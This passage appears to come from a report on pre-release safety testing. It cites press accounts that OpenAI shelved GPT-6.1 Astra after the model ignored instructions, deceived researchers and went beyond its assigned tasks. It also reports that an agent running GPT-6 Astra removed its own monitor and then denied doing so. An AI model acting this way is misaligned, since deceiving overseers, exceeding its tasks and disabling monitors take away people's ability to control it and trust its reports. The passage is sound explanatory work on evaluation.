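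Developers can also use tests of a model's dispositions to decide whether to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it did so because the model fell short of the company's safety standard. Gangwar (2026) cites reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

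The decision shows that a developer's tests can find bad dispositions that remain after training, and that the company was willing to act on the result. It doesn't show how many problems such tests miss. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and in October an agent running that model removed its own monitor and denied doing so.
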